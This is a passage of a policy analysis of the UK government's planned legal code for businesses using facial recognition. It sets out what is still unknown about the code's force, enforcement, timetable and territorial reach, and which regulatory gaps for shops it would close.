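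Sue Daley of techUK, a trade association for technology companies, said its members also wanted "clear, consistent regulation", which they considered crucial for public support.

### What the government has promised

The Home Office (2025) first proposed the reform for police forces and for public bodies with law enforcement functions, such as HM Revenue and Customs and the Environment Agency. Its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. Private companies outside the framework would still have to comply with data protection law. Big Brother Watch objected that the police already have to comply with that law too, so this was no reason to leave shops out of the framework.

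The government had planned to respond within 12 weeks but took almost nine months. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), it received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate emails, and did not treat them as representative of public opinion.

In its response of 4 November, the government extended the framework to other public bodies and promised "consistency" between law enforcement and the private sector, while recognising their different legal and operational contexts (Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026)). In an announcement the same day, it added the separate legal code for the private sector, which is meant to ensure that shops and other businesses using facial recognition to tackle crime do so responsibly and in a way that complements law enforcement.

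The second aim could work against the first. Rules that help shops and the police work together might lead to more sharing of images and alerts, unless the code also limits whom shops can report and for what. It is also unclear whether the code would apply to a shop that scans for people who have broken its house rules, or to measure how customers behave, because neither use obviously fits the stated purpose of tackling crime.

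Most of the details that would determine how well the code works are still missing:

| Question | What is known |
|---|---|
| **Legal force** | The government calls it a "legal code" but has not announced any penalty for a business that breaks it |
| **Enforcer** | None named; the new watchdog's announced powers concern the police |
| **Timetable** | No date for a draft or for the code to take effect |
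| **Territorial reach** | The public-sector framework is for England and Wales; the reach of the business code is not stated |
| **Legislation** | The Police Reform Bill is due to carry the framework, but had not reached Parliament by 17 November |

The phrase "legal code" could describe rules of very different strength. Breaking the Surveillance Camera Code, for example, does not by itself make anyone liable. The regulator's statutory code on data sharing is somewhat stronger, because courts and the regulator must consider it where relevant, but breaking it is not automatically unlawful either. Parliament would have to legislate further to make a breach an offence or punishable by a fine.

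Where the code applies matters because the big chains trade throughout the UK. The UK Parliament legislates on data protection, so a code made under that law could apply to every shop in the country. Policing, however, is devolved in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) reports that the Scottish government wants to establish that police use is lawful before any deployment begins. If the business code covered only the same territory as the framework for public bodies, Tesco would have to follow it in Carlisle but not across the Scottish border in Dumfries.

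### Which gaps the code would close

Of the critics' six complaints, the proposal deals best with the lack of legislation. The table assumes that Parliament passes the bill and that the bill provides for the business code.

| Alleged gap | Would the proposal close it for shops? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No Act on facial recognition | Yes, in form | The technology would have its own legislation, though the rules for shops would be in a code |
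| A camera code that shops can ignore | It might | Shops would have a code of their own, but its effect depends on whether they must comply |
| Different rules for police and shops | It might narrow it | The government promises consistency, but also two separate codes |
| No approval before use | No, on present plans | The government has not announced any such requirement for businesses |
| No public register | No, on present plans | The announcement does not mention one |
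| No independent appeal from a private list | No, on present plans | The announcement does not mention one |

The code could still deal with the last three. A requirement to notify a regulator before scanning would create a basic register at little cost, and the code could make membership of an ombudsman scheme a condition of sharing watchlists. This would not satisfy campaigners who want a ban, because a code on responsible use presupposes that some shops may scan their customers.

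Webster welcomed the promise of a business code on 17 November, but asked, "How will compliance in the commercial sector be enforced?" In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026), he also asked whether the new oversight body would have enough resources, and called for clear coordination with other regulators.

The Home Office has described only how the watchdog would deal with the police. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using facial recognition. Extending that power to shops would add less than it seems, because the Information Commission can already order a retailer to stop scanning faces. Its predecessor did not use that power against Facewatch.

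A new enforcer would make more difference if it had a duty to inspect shops and publish its findings. Webster proposes regular audits and site visits, with penalties for organisations that do not cooperate. Under the public-sector framework alone, the watchdog would oversee the 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales, along with other public bodies. To cover retailers with thousands of stores as well, it would need many more inspectors, or would have to concentrate on suppliers such as Facewatch and check a sample of their clients. If the government instead gives the job to the Information Commission, it will need to explain why a new code would lead to inspections when the existing law has not.
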